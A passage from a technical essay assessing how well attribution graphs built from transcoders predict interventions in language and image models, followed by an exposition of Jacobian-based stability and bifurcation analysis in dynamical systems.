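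A researcher who already suspects that an inactive feature matters can instead add it to the graph by hand, which takes only one more backward pass and reveals the negative edges that keep it inactive. But it is hard to choose the feature from tens of millions of candidates. Ameisen and colleagues note that adding features this way also gives up part of the method's main benefit, its ability to reveal mechanisms nobody had thought of.

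Their third idea, which they don't test, is to search automatically for features that are "one ablation away" from being active. A prompt of 20 tokens with 100 active features at each would need 2,000 ablations, and a program would have to check every inactive feature after each one. The search would also miss any feature with two suppressors that are each strong enough to keep it inactive. If the feature's default input is 3, its threshold is 1 and the two suppressors each contribute −3, removing either one leaves the preactivation at 0. Testing every pair of active features would take about two million ablations. Many of the features that became active might have no effect on the answer, so the results would need further filtering.

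Gong and colleagues prove that a completely dormant backup and an irrelevant component can have the same activation, the same derivative and the same effect when removed from the intact model, even though only the backup matters after something else fails. No score computed from those measurements can separate the two, which is why every reply needs a second prompt, a guess or an intervention.

Gong and colleagues use a method similar to the proposed search, but apply it to attention heads. They measure the damage from removing each candidate head, first in the intact model and then after removing a chosen set of main components, and rank the candidates by how much the damage increases. In the "Mary" example, this method ranked a randomly chosen backup head above a randomly chosen non-backup head 94 percent of the time, compared with 67 percent for the best method that used only the intact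 model. When they replaced the chosen set with other sets of three heads whose removal did similar damage, their method's figure fell to 40 percent, slightly worse than chance.

The method therefore depends on knowing which components to remove first. The ranking agreed with measured repair in eleven of twelve further tests, which covered four mechanisms, but the average rank correlation was only 0.12. It also needs two runs of the model for each candidate, which is easy for the 141 remaining heads of GPT-2 small but impractical for the 30 million features of the largest transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku.

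## How well the graphs predict interventions

Attribution graphs leave out how attention patterns, normalization denominators and silent features respond when a feature is changed. To find out how much this matters, researchers change features in the original model and compare the results with the graph's predictions. So far, the graphs have ranked effects fairly well and predicted their direction reasonably well one layer later, but they often misjudge the size of effects in layers beyond that. The main tests on language models hold attention patterns fixed, so they can't detect errors caused by freezing them.

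### Changing a feature in the original model

The original model contains no transcoder features, so experimenters alter the output of an MLP instead. With a per-layer transcoder, they can remove a feature by subtracting its decoder vector, scaled by its activation, from the output of one MLP. The rest of the model then runs as usual. Mazur and colleagues tested their image-generator graphs this way.

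Cross-layer features are harder to remove because they write to many layers. Suppose a feature writes 1 at layer 2 and 0.5 at layer 3, and that layer 3 of the original model produces the 0.5 in response to the 1. Subtracting the 1 at layer 2 already removes the 0.5, so subtracting 0.5 at layer 3 as well removes it twice.

Ameisen and colleagues avoid this double counting with constrained patching. They choose a range of layers, adjust the recorded MLP outputs in that range by the change in the feature's contribution, and hold them at the adjusted values, so only the MLPs after the range respond to the intervention. This also blocks indirect effects within the range. In the acronym example, the "Analytics" features affect the answer mainly through features at layer 13 and beyond. If the range extends past those layers, suppressing "Analytics" has less effect on the answer because the fixed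 MLP outputs can't pass the change on.

Their alternative, iterative patching, recomputes the transcoder features layer by layer within the range, so each can respond to earlier changes. This captures indirect effects, but it relies on the transcoder to predict them, and errors accumulate as the method repeatedly encodes and decodes the features. Ameisen and colleagues prefer constrained patching for checking edges because it is more precise.

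Constrained patching requires choosing a layer range, and the case studies typically use whichever of several tested ranges had the largest effect. This is a reasonable way to find out whether an effect exists, but it biases the estimate of its size upward.

### Ranking the effects

Ameisen and colleagues removed every feature, one at a time, on 20 prompts and measured how far each removal shifted the model's output probabilities. A feature's total influence along all paths in the graph predicted this shift better than its direct edges to the output did, and both predicted it better than the feature's activation did. The multi-step paths therefore contain useful information about the original model.

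For pairs of features, they then removed the first feature and compared the change in the second's activation with the influence the graph predicted. They applied each removal from the feature's own layer to two layers later, a range they call arbitrary. The average Spearman correlation, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and around 0 when they are unrelated, was 0.72. In the three examples they plot, few pairs have a large predicted influence but no measured effect, or a large measured effect but no predicted influence.

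A rank correlation doesn't test the size of the predictions. If a graph predicts effects of 1, 2 and 3 and the measured effects are 0.01, 5 and 6, the correlation is still 1. The test also ignores signs, because influence is calculated from absolute edge weights. A graph that showed one feature exciting another would score just as well if the first suppressed the second.

Mazur and colleagues ran a similar test on 86 graphs for the image generator FLUX.1[schnell]. For each graph, they removed each of the 30 most influential features in turn from the unmodified model and measured the change in the preactivations of the other 29. The test was more demanding in one respect, because the attention patterns and normalization denominators could change in response. They later repeated it on two other image generators.

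| Graphs | Attention patterns during the test | Mean Spearman correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Language model, 20 prompts | Fixed | 0.72 |
| FLUX.1[schnell], 51 graphs of image features | Free to change | 0.68 |
| FLUX.1[schnell], 35 graphs of text features | Free to change | 0.55 |
| FLUX.1[dev], 80 graphs of image features | Free to change | 0.62 |
| SD3.5-medium, 80 graphs of image features | Free to change | 0.58 |

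The table shows that a graph with frozen attention can rank effects moderately well in a model whose attention is free to change. The difference between the first row and the others does not isolate the effect of freezing attention, because the models, transcoders and procedures also differ. Results for individual graphs vary widely, from 0.35 to 0.90 for image features in FLUX.1[schnell]. The 86 graphs come from the researchers' own case studies, so they are not a random sample.

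The Pearson correlation, which gives more weight to large effects, was higher, at 0.77 for image features and 0.74 for text features. The graphs identify the few strongest connections well, but among weaker ones, two connections with the same predicted influence can differ tenfold or more in their actual effect. Tripling the number of backward passes on 30 of the targets doubled the number of nodes in the pruned graph but raised the Spearman correlation only from 0.66 to 0.69.

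### Direction and size

To test more than rankings, Ameisen and colleagues made the same changes in the local replacement model and the original model, then compared the effects on later layers. They altered one token position at a time by adding a feature's encoder vector, adding a random vector or changing an upstream feature. They consider changing an upstream feature the closest to what happens on real text.

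One layer later, the changes in the two models had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 and a normalized squared error of about 0.4. A cosine of 0.8 corresponds to an angle of about 37 degrees. If the error is relative to the squared length of the true change, and the predicted change is $r$ times as long as the true one, then

$$\text{error} = 1 + r^2 - 2rc,$$

where $c$ is the cosine similarity. With $c = 0.8$, a prediction of the correct length has an error of 0.4, and the smallest possible error is 0.36. One layer later, then, most of the error comes from the wrong direction. If the predicted change were twice as long as the true one, the error would be 1.8, which is worse than predicting no change at all, since that has an error of 1.

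The discrepancies compound over later layers. Errors in direction grow gradually, but Ameisen and colleagues describe the effect on size as potentially "catastrophically detrimental". They suspect that the fixed normalization denominators are the cause, since the sizes can be far off even where the directions still agree. One could check this by letting the denominators respond in the replacement model and seeing whether the sizes recover.

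The researchers also froze attention in the original model, so fixed attention patterns cannot explain these errors. The comparison measures only the errors from the transcoders, the constant error terms and the denominators. On a prompt like the "Aunt Sally" one, where it matters most which position the model attends to, the two models could agree perfectly in this test and still behave differently if attention could change.

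Larger transcoders reconstructed MLP outputs more accurately, but they predicted the direction of changes slightly less well, and their errors in the size of changes grew faster. Per-layer transcoders had similar cosine similarities. Their squared error was lower one layer after the intervention, but in the largest ones it accumulated somewhat faster over several layers.

### Effects that the experiment guarantees

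Many of the case-study interventions gave the expected result despite these errors, partly because the experiments nearly guarantee some of the results. Suppose a graph has a path from feature A through B and C to an output token. The edge from A to B is A's contribution to B under fixed attention patterns. Suppressing A while holding attention fixed subtracts that same contribution, so B is almost certain to fall, and entirely certain if the patching range ends at B's layer.

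Predicted changes in C and the output are the real test, because they occur only if the original MLPs pass on the change in B. Ameisen and colleagues also make this point and call these later changes knock-on effects. In the acronym example, if suppressing a word reduces the letter features, that is therefore weak evidence, and a change in the features for "DA" or in the final answer is more informative.

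The addition problem "36+59=" is a harder test. In Claude 3.5 Haiku's graph, one set of paths works out the last digit of the sum and another estimates its size. When the researchers suppressed the features for a final digit of 6, the last-digit paths weakened and the size paths stayed mostly intact, as the graph implies. The model confidently answered 98 instead of 95. The tens digit is still correct, and 8 is the last digit of 9+9. By the same logic, suppressing the features for a final digit of 9 should give 92, because 6+6 ends in 2, but the model answered 91. The graph correctly showed which part of the computation would fail, but it did not reliably predict what the model would answer instead.

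### How strong an intervention has to be

If a graph's weights were accurate for interventions, setting a feature to zero would remove its contribution and have a predictable effect. In practice, this often changes the output too little, so researchers multiply the feature's activation by a negative number. If $E$ is the feature's total linear contribution to a target and $m$ is the multiplier, the frozen model predicts a change of

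$$(m - 1)\,E,$$

as long as no other feature crosses its threshold. Setting the feature to zero subtracts $E$, reversing its sign subtracts $2E$, and a multiplier of −5 subtracts $6E$. In the acronym example, reversing the one feature for a second letter of A barely changed the answer, but a multiplier of −5 had a visible effect. The graph shows this feature acting through the "DA" features rather than directly on the answer. It is also a single feature, while the group for a first letter of D has six.

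Ameisen and colleagues suspect that they have to overcompensate because their interventions capture only part of each mechanism. This is plausible because error nodes and omitted features can carry the same information. They fixed attention patterns in their experiments, so compensation between heads is unlikely to be the reason, but self-repair by later MLPs or normalization is possible. A successful strong intervention shows that a feature can push the model in the expected direction. It is weaker evidence of how much the feature contributes on the prompt, especially since such a large change can put the model in a state far from any that ordinary text would produce.

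The image-generator experiments used even stronger interventions, with multipliers typically between −15 and −80. A multiplier of −80 subtracts 81 times a feature's original contribution. Attention could change in response to these interventions. The researchers judged the finished images, which also depend on many layers that the graphs do not cover.

Some of these experiments tested predictions that a feature would have little effect. In graphs for a feature that represents reflections, one source in the preceding layer had roughly ten times the influence of any other. Suppressing that source blurred or weakened many reflections, and the reflecting surface stayed intact in 38 of the 44 affected images. Suppressing two features with about 1 percent as much influence left all 85 images unchanged.

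Mazur and colleagues also compared graphs with simpler ways of choosing which features to change. Image generators often ignore an unusual color in a prompt and, for example, draw a red stop sign when asked for a white one. The researchers suppressed a feature for red and three others, chosen either from the red feature's graph or because they often fire at the same time as the red feature. Across eight prompts with 30 images each, the graph's choices produced the requested color 82 percent of the time, compared with 77 percent for the simpler method, a difference that was not statistically significant. The graph's choices made the object unrecognizable in 14 percent of images, compared with 22 percent for the simpler method.

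The graph's advantage was larger on two other generators, where an AI model judged the images. In FLUX.1[dev], among images that would otherwise have shown the usual red, interventions chosen using the graph gave the requested color 82 percent of the time and ruined 7 percent of the images. The simpler method gave the requested color 63 percent of the time and ruined 31 percent. In SD3.5-medium, the interventions chosen using the graph succeeded 66 percent of the time but still ruined a third of the images.

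### When the transcoder responds differently from the MLP

Freezing is only one source of error. A transcoder learns to match an MLP's outputs on its training text, and it can do that without responding to changes as the MLP does. Suppose, for example, that an MLP returns the absolute values of its two inputs, and the input (1, 1) appears very often in the training text. A faithful transcoder would use one feature for each input. But a transcoder rewarded for sparsity could use a single feature that averages the two inputs and writes the average to both outputs. This reconstructs (1, 1) without error. But if an intervention changes the input to (0, 1), the MLP returns (0, 1) and the transcoder returns (0.5, 0.5). Anthropic's *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness* (2025) studies this general problem.

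Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, looked for such mismatches by comparing 13 openly available transcoders with a simple alternative that keeps only the most active neurons at each token, usually around 50. On its own, the alternative performed poorly. With a trained linear correction, it reconstructed the MLP output much less accurately than the transcoders did, but the model's predictions stayed closer to the original ones. Some of what transcoders learn therefore improves reconstruction without bringing the model's predictions closer to the original ones.

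They also compared the Jacobians of the transcoder and the MLP by flattening each into a vector and calculating their cosine similarity. For one transcoder in a late layer of the 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3, the similarity was only about 0.3. Nearly all of it came from what they call neuron features, which are transcoder features whose encoder and decoder vectors closely match those of a single MLP neuron. The similarity was still about 0.3 with only the neuron features, and about 0.05 with only the rest.

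This is compatible with the cosine similarity of 0.8 that Ameisen and colleagues found. They followed particular changes through a whole layer, and part of each change travels along the residual connection, which is the same in both models. Shabalin and Piotrowski compared the MLP and its transcoder alone, in every direction at once, including directions that may rarely matter on real text. They also tested small changes rather than interventions, and mainly studied per-layer transcoders. Still, a similarity of 0.3 suggests that graphs would mispredict some interventions even if attention and normalization never changed.

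Features that don't match a neuron are also less reproducible. Shabalin and Piotrowski trained pairs of transcoders that differed only in their random starting values. Each transcoder had a million features, but only about 22,000 features in one had a close match in the other. Graphs built from two equally accurate transcoders could therefore describe the same computation with largely different features. But the neuron features can matter a great deal. Removing the contributions of the neuron features involved in addition reduced an 8-billion-parameter Llama model's accuracy on addition problems from 94 to 31 percent.

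### Scores calculated inside the graph

Testing every graph with interventions takes a lot of compute, so researchers often report a replacement score and a completeness score instead. Both scores range from 0 to 1 and measure how much of a graph's influence comes from interpretable nodes rather than error nodes.

All influence on the output starts at either a token embedding or an error node, and the replacement score is the share that starts at embeddings. A program computes it by tracing influence back through the graph, using the rescaled absolute edge weights from pruning. If the output gets 90 percent of its input from a feature and 10 percent from an error node, and the feature gets 60 percent of its input from an embedding and 40 percent from another error node, the replacement score is 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54.

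The completeness score penalizes error nodes less because it counts only direct input to each node. It is the average share of each node's direct input that does not come from error nodes, weighted by the node's influence on the output. In the example, the shares are 0.9 for the output and 0.6 for the feature, so the average lies between them. On the prompt "Examiner interviews are available via", graphs from cross-layer and per-layer transcoders had nearly equal completeness scores, 0.80 and 0.78, but their replacement scores were 0.61 and 0.37.

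*Cross-Layer TopK* (Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports some recent values for Qwen3-8B. Its method fixes the total number of active features per token and lets training determine how to divide them among the layers. The paper compares this method with a version that allows the same number of active features in every layer and with the JumpReLU design that Ameisen and colleagues used.

| Transcoder | Active features per token | Reconstruction error | Replacement score | Completeness score |
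|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared budget | 360 | 27.1% | 0.617 | 0.902 |
| Equal budget per layer | 360 | 27.6% | 0.577 | 0.894 |
| JumpReLU | 452 | 32.2% | 0.589 | 0.897 |

JumpReLU scored higher than the equal-budget version even though its reconstructions were clearly worse. Zhuo and colleagues attribute this to JumpReLU's larger number of active features, which gives influence more paths that avoid error nodes. In the extreme case, a graph that uses all of a model's original neurons would be exact but almost impossible to read. Shabalin and Piotrowski point out that such a graph has a replacement score of 1 because there is nothing left to reconstruct.

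Neither score measures how well a graph explains attention, because freezing attention creates no error node. In the earlier example with feature $b$, the graph could have perfect scores while omitting the feature that determines the sign of the output. A completeness score of 0.9 means that, given the attention patterns and denominators, about 90 percent of the direct input to the important nodes comes from nodes other than error nodes. It does not mean that the graph explains 90 percent of the model's behavior.

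### Would another approximation predict better?

Attribution patching, which Neel Nanda described in 2023, predicts interventions using the true derivative, which includes the effects that freezing omits. It estimates the results of activation patching, an experiment that replaces an internal activation with its value from another run. Activation patching needs a separate run for each component, whereas attribution patching estimates the effects of all of them with one backward pass. It multiplies each activation's change by the output's derivative with respect to that activation.

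The estimate can fail badly when attention is saturated, with nearly all of a head's weight on one position, because the softmax's derivative is then close to zero. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues addressed this in *AtP\** (2024) by recalculating the softmax for changed queries and keys instead of using its derivative. They also addressed a second failure, in which a component's direct and indirect effects nearly cancel, so that a small error in either hides the component's importance.

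*When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026) proposes a second-order correction. In general, such a correction also takes into account how quickly the derivative itself changes. For a single input that changes by $\delta$, the estimate becomes

$$f(x+\delta) \approx f(x) + f'(x)\,\delta + \tfrac{1}{2} f''(x)\,\delta^2 .$$

The attention heads from the earlier examples show when the extra term helps. The table gives the change in each head's output, with the feature starting at 1.

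| Intervention | True change | Frozen attention | First order | Second order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove $a$ | −0.88 | −0.50 | −1.50 | −1.00 |
| Double $a$ | 1.64 | 0.50 | 1.50 | 2.00 |
| Remove $b$ | −1.52 | 0 | −0.84 | −2.12 |
| Remove $b$, saturated head | −2.00 | 0 | −0.002 | −0.02 |

The second-order estimate is much better for removing $a$, slightly better for removing $b$, and worse for doubling $a$. For the saturated head, it predicts only 1 percent of the true change, because the softmax is so flat at the starting point that its curvature is also tiny. Recalculating the softmax gives the exact answer in both $b$ rows, since the head's output is linear in its attention weights. In a full model, later nonlinear layers would introduce new errors.

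Freezing attention can still predict the effects of real interventions better than the derivative does. *RelP* compared its rules, which hold attention weights constant, with attribution patching on the "Mary and John" task. For the MLP outputs of GPT-2 Large, the correlation with activation patching was 0.956 for *RelP* and 0.006 for attribution patching. However, *RelP* also changes how the backward pass treats normalization and activation functions, so frozen attention may not be the main reason for the improvement.

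Research on relevance propagation has produced conflicting results on whether to freeze attention. AttnLRP sends part of the relevance back through the softmax, while CP-LRP treats the attention weights as constant. The 2024 paper that introduced AttnLRP found it more faithful than CP-LRP on several language and vision models. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* later used a different test, comparing relevance scores with the effect of removing one input at a time, and found that skipping the softmax brought the scores closer to those effects, especially in the middle and late layers.

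## What a Jacobian says about a dynamical system

Scientists approximated nonlinear systems with linear ones long before attribution graphs existed. In stability analysis, they use the Jacobian, the matrix of partial derivatives introduced earlier, to determine whether a system at rest will return to rest after a small disturbance. The method is reliable near the point where they compute the Jacobian, and mathematicians know fairly precisely what it cannot determine farther away.

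### States, equilibria and linearization

A dynamical system has a state, which is a list of numbers describing it at one moment, and a rule for how the state changes. For a pendulum, the state is the angle and the speed. In continuous time, the rule is a differential equation, $dx/dt = f(x)$. A trajectory is the path the state follows from a given start. An equilibrium is a state $x^*$ with $f(x^*) = 0$, so a system that starts there stays there.

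One example will serve for most of this section. Its state is a single number $x$, and $h$ is a constant that an experimenter can adjust:

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = x - x^3 + h.$$

At $h = 0$ the right-hand side is zero at −1, 0 and 1. It is negative between −1 and 0 and positive between 0 and 1, so a state near 0 moves away from 0, toward −1 or 1.

To linearize at an equilibrium, write the state as $x^* + u$, where $u$ is a small deviation, and expand $f$ in powers of $u$. The constant term is $f(x^*)$, which is zero. The next term is the Jacobian $J$ times $u$, and everything after that is at least quadratic in $u$. Dropping the quadratic and higher terms leaves $du/dt = Ju$. For the example at −1, the full expansion is

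$$\frac{du}{dt} = -2u + 3u^2 - u^3,$$

so the Jacobian is just the slope −2. The linear equation has the solution $u(t) = u(0)\,e^{-2t}$, in which the deviation halves every 0.35 time units. The slope at 1 is also −2. At 0 it is +1, and deviations grow.

The constant term vanishes only because the point is an equilibrium. At any other point the system is already moving, and the linear equation describes the motion only while the state stays near that point.

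### The eigenvalue test

When the state has several components, $J$ is a matrix, and a deviation can grow in one direction while it shrinks in another. If $Jv = \lambda v$ for some direction $v$ and real number $\lambda$, then $\lambda$ is an eigenvalue of $J$. A deviation along $v$ stays on that line and changes as $e^{\lambda t}$, so it grows if $\lambda$ is positive and shrinks if $\lambda$ is negative. If an eigenvalue is complex, the deviation oscillates, and the real part determines whether the oscillation grows or dies out.

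If every eigenvalue of the Jacobian at an equilibrium has a negative real part, the equilibrium is asymptotically stable, meaning every trajectory that starts close enough stays close and converges to it. If any eigenvalue has a positive real part, the equilibrium is unstable.

Venturi, in *Stability analysis of equilibria in nonlinear systems*, applies the test to two species that compete for a resource:

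$$\frac{dx_1}{dt} = x_1(3 - x_1 - 2x_2), \qquad \frac{dx_2}{dt} = x_2(2 - x_1 - x_2).$$

The species could coexist at (1, 1), where the Jacobian is

$$J = \begin{pmatrix} -1 & -2 \\ -1 & -1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The Jacobian at the coexistence equilibrium has eigenvalues of about −2.41 and 0.41, so that equilibrium is unstable. The equilibria (3, 0) and (0, 2), where one species has died out, are both stable.

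The test is inconclusive when the largest real part is exactly zero, because stability then depends on the dropped terms. Venturi works through two systems whose Jacobians at the origin both have eigenvalues 0 and −1, but the origin is stable in one and unstable in the other.

### Repeated maps

Some systems change in steps, with a rule $x_{k+1} = f(x_k)$ that computes each state from the one before. An equilibrium of such a system, usually called a fixed point, satisfies $f(x^*) = x^*$. Each step multiplies a small deviation from the fixed point by the Jacobian at $x^*$, so the deviation shrinks if every eigenvalue has an absolute value below 1 and grows in some direction if any eigenvalue has an absolute value above 1.

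The example becomes a map if a computer advances it in steps of length $\Delta$:

$$x_{k+1} = x_k + \Delta\,(x_k - x_k^3 + h).$$

At $h = 0$ the fixed points are still −1, 0 and 1, but the eigenvalue at −1 is now $1 - 2\Delta$. With $\Delta = 0.1$ it is 0.8, so each step removes a fifth of a small deviation. With $\Delta = 0.75$ it is −0.5, so the state overshoots at every step but still converges. With $\Delta = 1.1$ it is −1.2, so the overshoots grow. The equilibrium is then unstable for this map, although it is stable for the differential equation, so it matters which stability test one applies.

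### The Hartman–Grobman theorem

The eigenvalue test determines whether nearby trajectories converge. A stronger result, which Philip Hartman and David Grobman proved independently around 1960, covers the whole pattern of trajectories near an equilibrium $x^*$. It applies when $f$ is continuously differentiable and $x^*$ is hyperbolic, meaning that no eigenvalue of the Jacobian $J$ has a real part of zero. (For a map, hyperbolic means that no eigenvalue has an absolute value of 1.) On some neighborhood of $x^*$, a continuous change of coordinates with a continuous inverse then turns the trajectories of the nonlinear system into those of $du/dt = Ju$ and preserves the direction of time.

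Two phrases in the theorem limit its use. One is "some neighborhood", because the theorem doesn't give its size. Crawford, in *Introduction to bifurcation theory*, makes the same point about the stability test. Consider the family

$$\frac{du}{dt} = -2u + k u^2 .$$

The slope at 0 is −2 for every $k$, so systems with different values of $k$ have the same Jacobian there. But they differ in how far above 0 a state can start and still return. There is a second, unstable equilibrium at $u = 2/k$, and any state beyond it grows without bound. This limit is 1 for $k = 2$ and 0.001 for $k = 2{,}000$.

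The other phrase, "continuous change of coordinates", allows a great deal of stretching. The equations $dx/dt = -2x$ and $dy/dt = -200y$ are equivalent in this sense, although the second converges a hundred times faster. For positive values, $y = x^{100}$ converts the first into the second. As the lecture notes *MATH 552 (2023W1) Lecture 8* (2023) state, two hyperbolic equilibria in continuous time are locally equivalent whenever they have the same number of stable directions and the same number of unstable ones. The theorem therefore guarantees the qualitative picture, but not how accurate the linear equation's numbers are at a given distance from the equilibrium.

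| Start at $h = 0$ | Linear prediction after 1 time unit | True state after 1 time unit | Final state |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.9 | −0.986 | −0.984 | −1 |
| −0.1 | −0.878 | −0.264 | −1 |
| 0.1 | −0.851 | 0.264 | 1 |

The linearization at −1 is accurate for the trajectory that starts at −0.9. For the start at −0.1, it gives the right destination but a badly wrong speed. For the start at 0.1, both the speed and the destination are wrong.

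It is tempting to conclude that linear descriptions are always confined to a small region, but that is not quite right. Kvalheim and Sontag (2025), in *Global linearization without hyperbolicity*, prove that a linearizing change of coordinates exists on the entire set of states that converge to an asymptotically stable equilibrium, provided that solutions exist for all past and future time. The example doesn't meet that last condition, since trajectories that start beyond −1 or 1 reach infinity in finite time when run backward. Even so, one can write down suitable coordinates for every negative $x$:

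$$y = \frac{1}{x^2} - 1, \qquad \frac{dy}{dt} = -2y .$$

This equation is exact. A starting value of −0.1 corresponds to $y = 99$, which falls to 13.4 after one time unit. Converting back gives −0.264, the true value in the table. But finding $y$ required the whole nonlinear equation, because the slope at −1 is not enough to determine it.

The new coordinate also goes to infinity as $x$ approaches 0, and no other choice avoids this kind of problem. *Linearizability of flows by embeddings* (Kvalheim and Arathoon, 2023) shows that if a system on a connected space has a compact attractor (such as a stable equilibrium) that attracts only part of the space, no continuous embedding makes the whole system linear, even in a space of more dimensions. A trajectory that leaves the equilibrium at 0 and settles at 1 shows why, because no trajectory of a linear system can leave one equilibrium and settle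 at another.

### Other stable states and their basins

A stable state's basin of attraction is the set of starting states from which the system converges to it. At $h = 0$, the basin of −1 is every negative number and the basin of 1 is every positive number, with the unstable equilibrium at 0 as the boundary. A Jacobian computed at −1 contains no information about the state at 1 or the location of this boundary, as the family with the constant $k$ showed.

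In the competition model, the basin boundary is a curve through (1, 1), and which species survives depends on which side of it the populations start on. The Jacobian at (1, 1) gives the curve's direction at that point, which is along the vector $(\sqrt{2}, 1)$. Following the curve further requires the nonlinear equations.

Menck, Heitzig and colleagues (2013), in *How basin stability complements the linear-stability paradigm*, argue that linear stability is "inherently local" and therefore a poor measure of how well a state withstands large disturbances. They propose measuring the volume of the state's basin of attraction. Basins in many dimensions are hard to map, so they pick starting states at random from a chosen region, simulate each one and count how many converge to the state of interest. With 500 starts, the standard error of the estimated share is below 0.023 in any number of dimensions.

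The two measures can rank systems in opposite orders. Menck and colleagues simulated networks of 100 coupled oscillators and measured the stability of the synchronized state, in which all the oscillators move in step. As they rewired the networks from regular to random, the usual linear measure improved steadily, but the share of starting states that led to synchrony fell. Real power grids and neural networks are more regular than the networks with the best linear stability. Menck and colleagues conjecture that this is partly because real networks need large basins.

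Basin volume can also stay large when a state is about to disappear. In the cubic example, 50 percent of starting points spread evenly between −2 and 2 converge to the left-hand state at $h = 0$, and 37 percent still do at $h = 0.38$, but by $h = 0.39$ the state no longer exists. The distance from the state to its basin boundary is a much better warning here, because it shrinks from 1 to about 0.11 between $h = 0$ and $h = 0.38$.

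### Changing a parameter

If $h$ rises slightly, the stable state near −1 moves. As long as the Jacobian has no zero eigenvalue, the implicit function theorem guarantees that the equilibrium persists for small changes and gives the rate at which it shifts. Venturi, in *Bifurcations in n-dimensional nonlinear dynamical systems*, writes it as

$$\frac{dx^*}{dh} = -J^{-1}\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial h} .$$

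In the example, $J = -2$ and $\partial f/\partial h = 1$, so the state should move by half the change in $h$. For $h = 0.4$, this predicts a stable state at −0.8.

| $h$ | Predicted left state | Actual left state | Slope there | Basin boundary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1 | −1 | −2 | 0 |
| 0.1 | −0.95 | −0.946 | −1.68 | −0.101 |
| 0.2 | −0.90 | −0.879 | −1.32 | −0.209 |
| 0.3 | −0.85 | −0.786 | −0.86 | −0.339 |
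| 0.38 | −0.81 | −0.630 | −0.19 | −0.523 |
| 0.4 | −0.80 | none | none | none |

The prediction is good for small $h$ but later fails completely. At $h = 2/\sqrt{27}$, or about 0.385, the stable state and the unstable one meet at −0.577 and disappear. For any larger $h$, the only equilibrium is the one on the right, and at $h = 0.4$ the system ends up at about 1.16.

At $h = 0.4$, the right-hand side is only 0.015 near −0.577, so a system released at −1 takes about 19 time units to reach 1. Someone who watched only the first few time units would probably think it had settled slightly to the right of the predicted −0.8.

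If $h$ is lowered back to 0.3, the system stays at about 1.13, even though the state near −0.79 exists again, because both states are stable. The system returns to the negative state only when $h$ falls below −0.385. This dependence on history is called hysteresis. *Data-driven discovery and control of multistable nonlinear systems and hysteresis* (2026) uses the same cubic equation to test a neural network that has to learn a hysteresis loop from data and steer the system around it.

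The critical value of $h$ also depends on the other constants. If the term $x$ becomes $\beta x$, the left state vanishes at $h = 2(\beta/3)^{3/2}$, which is 0.385 for $\beta = 1$ and 0.136 for $\beta = 0.5$. On a plot of $\beta$ against $h$, the critical values form two curves that meet in a cusp at the origin. *Cusp bifurcation* (Guckenheimer and Kuznetsov, 2007) describes the general case. There are three equilibria between the curves, and two of them disappear when the parameters cross either curve.

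### What a tracked Jacobian detects

A bifurcation is a qualitative change of this kind, in which the number or stability of a system's long-run states changes as a parameter passes a critical value. Jacobians can describe bifurcations, despite examples like the failed prediction of −0.8. The slope in the table rises from −2 to −0.86 to −0.19, and it reaches zero exactly where the state disappears. Recomputing the Jacobian at the current equilibrium as $h$ increases therefore gives warning of the bifurcation.

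The Hartman–Grobman theorem explains why this works in general. Near a hyperbolic equilibrium, the pattern of trajectories is the same as in the linear system, so it cannot change qualitatively until the equilibrium stops being hyperbolic. Crawford sorts the typical cases by what the eigenvalues do at that moment:

- A single real eigenvalue reaches zero. Usually two equilibria merge and vanish, as in the cubic example, which is called a saddle-node bifurcation.
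- A pair of complex eigenvalues reaches the imaginary axis. This is a Hopf bifurcation, which leaves the number of equilibria unchanged and typically creates or destroys an oscillation.
- In a map, an eigenvalue can also reach −1. The system then typically gains or loses a cycle that alternates between two states. The cubic map reaches this point at $\Delta = 1$.

A continuous-time system with one component cannot oscillate, so a Hopf bifurcation needs at least two components. The course notes *Hopf Bifurcation* include an example in which the eigenvalues at the origin are $a \pm i$. For negative $a$, every trajectory spirals into the origin. For positive $a$, every trajectory except the one resting at the origin approaches a circle of radius $\sqrt{a}$. The eigenvalues give the critical value, $a = 0$, but the radius depends on the nonlinear terms.

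All of these are local bifurcations, since they occur in an arbitrarily small region around the equilibrium. Detecting one requires Jacobians at several parameter values, because a single slope of −0.86 is compatible with a state that is about to vanish or one that never will. Even the slope's rate of change may not help much. At $h = 0$ the slope rises at a rate of 3 per unit of $h$, which would bring it to zero at $h = 0.67$. The state vanishes well before that, because the slope rises more and more steeply as the bifurcation approaches.

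Disturbances also fade more slowly when the slope is near zero. In the example, a small disturbance halves in 0.35 time units at $h = 0$ and in about 3.7 at $h = 0.38$. Researchers who study ecosystems and climate look for this slowing in data as an early warning of collapse.

### Changes that escape it

Global bifurcations rearrange trajectories over a large part of the state space, and they can leave every equilibrium's eigenvalues untouched. Venturi gives the system

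$$\frac{dx_1}{dt} = x_1^2 - 1, \qquad \frac{dx_2}{dt} = -x_1 x_2 + \mu\,(x_1^2 - 1).$$

The system has equilibria at (1, 0) and (−1, 0). For every value of $\mu$, the eigenvalues are 2 and −1 at the first and −2 and 1 at the second. When $\mu = 0$, the trajectory that leaves (1, 0) toward the left runs straight to (−1, 0). For any positive $\mu$, however small, it misses that point and goes toward $x_2 = -\infty$, and for any negative $\mu$ it goes toward $+\infty$. The trajectory's destination therefore changes abruptly at $\mu = 0$, even though the eigenvalues stay constant.

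A stable state can also vanish without warning when the rule has a jump in it. Menck and colleagues describe a simple model of the Amazon in which trees grow only if forest cover exceeds a threshold, which rises as the climate becomes drier. With a growth rate of 1 and a death rate of 0.2, forest cover settles at 0.8, where the slope is −0.8. The slope is the same whether the threshold is 0.3 or 0.79. Once the threshold passes 0.8, the forest state disappears. Recovery does not slow beforehand, even though a forest with a threshold of 0.79 would not survive losing 2 percent of its trees.

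Finally, a parameter can change too fast. *Tipping points in open systems* (2011) studies the equation

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = (x + \lambda)^2 - \mu ,$$

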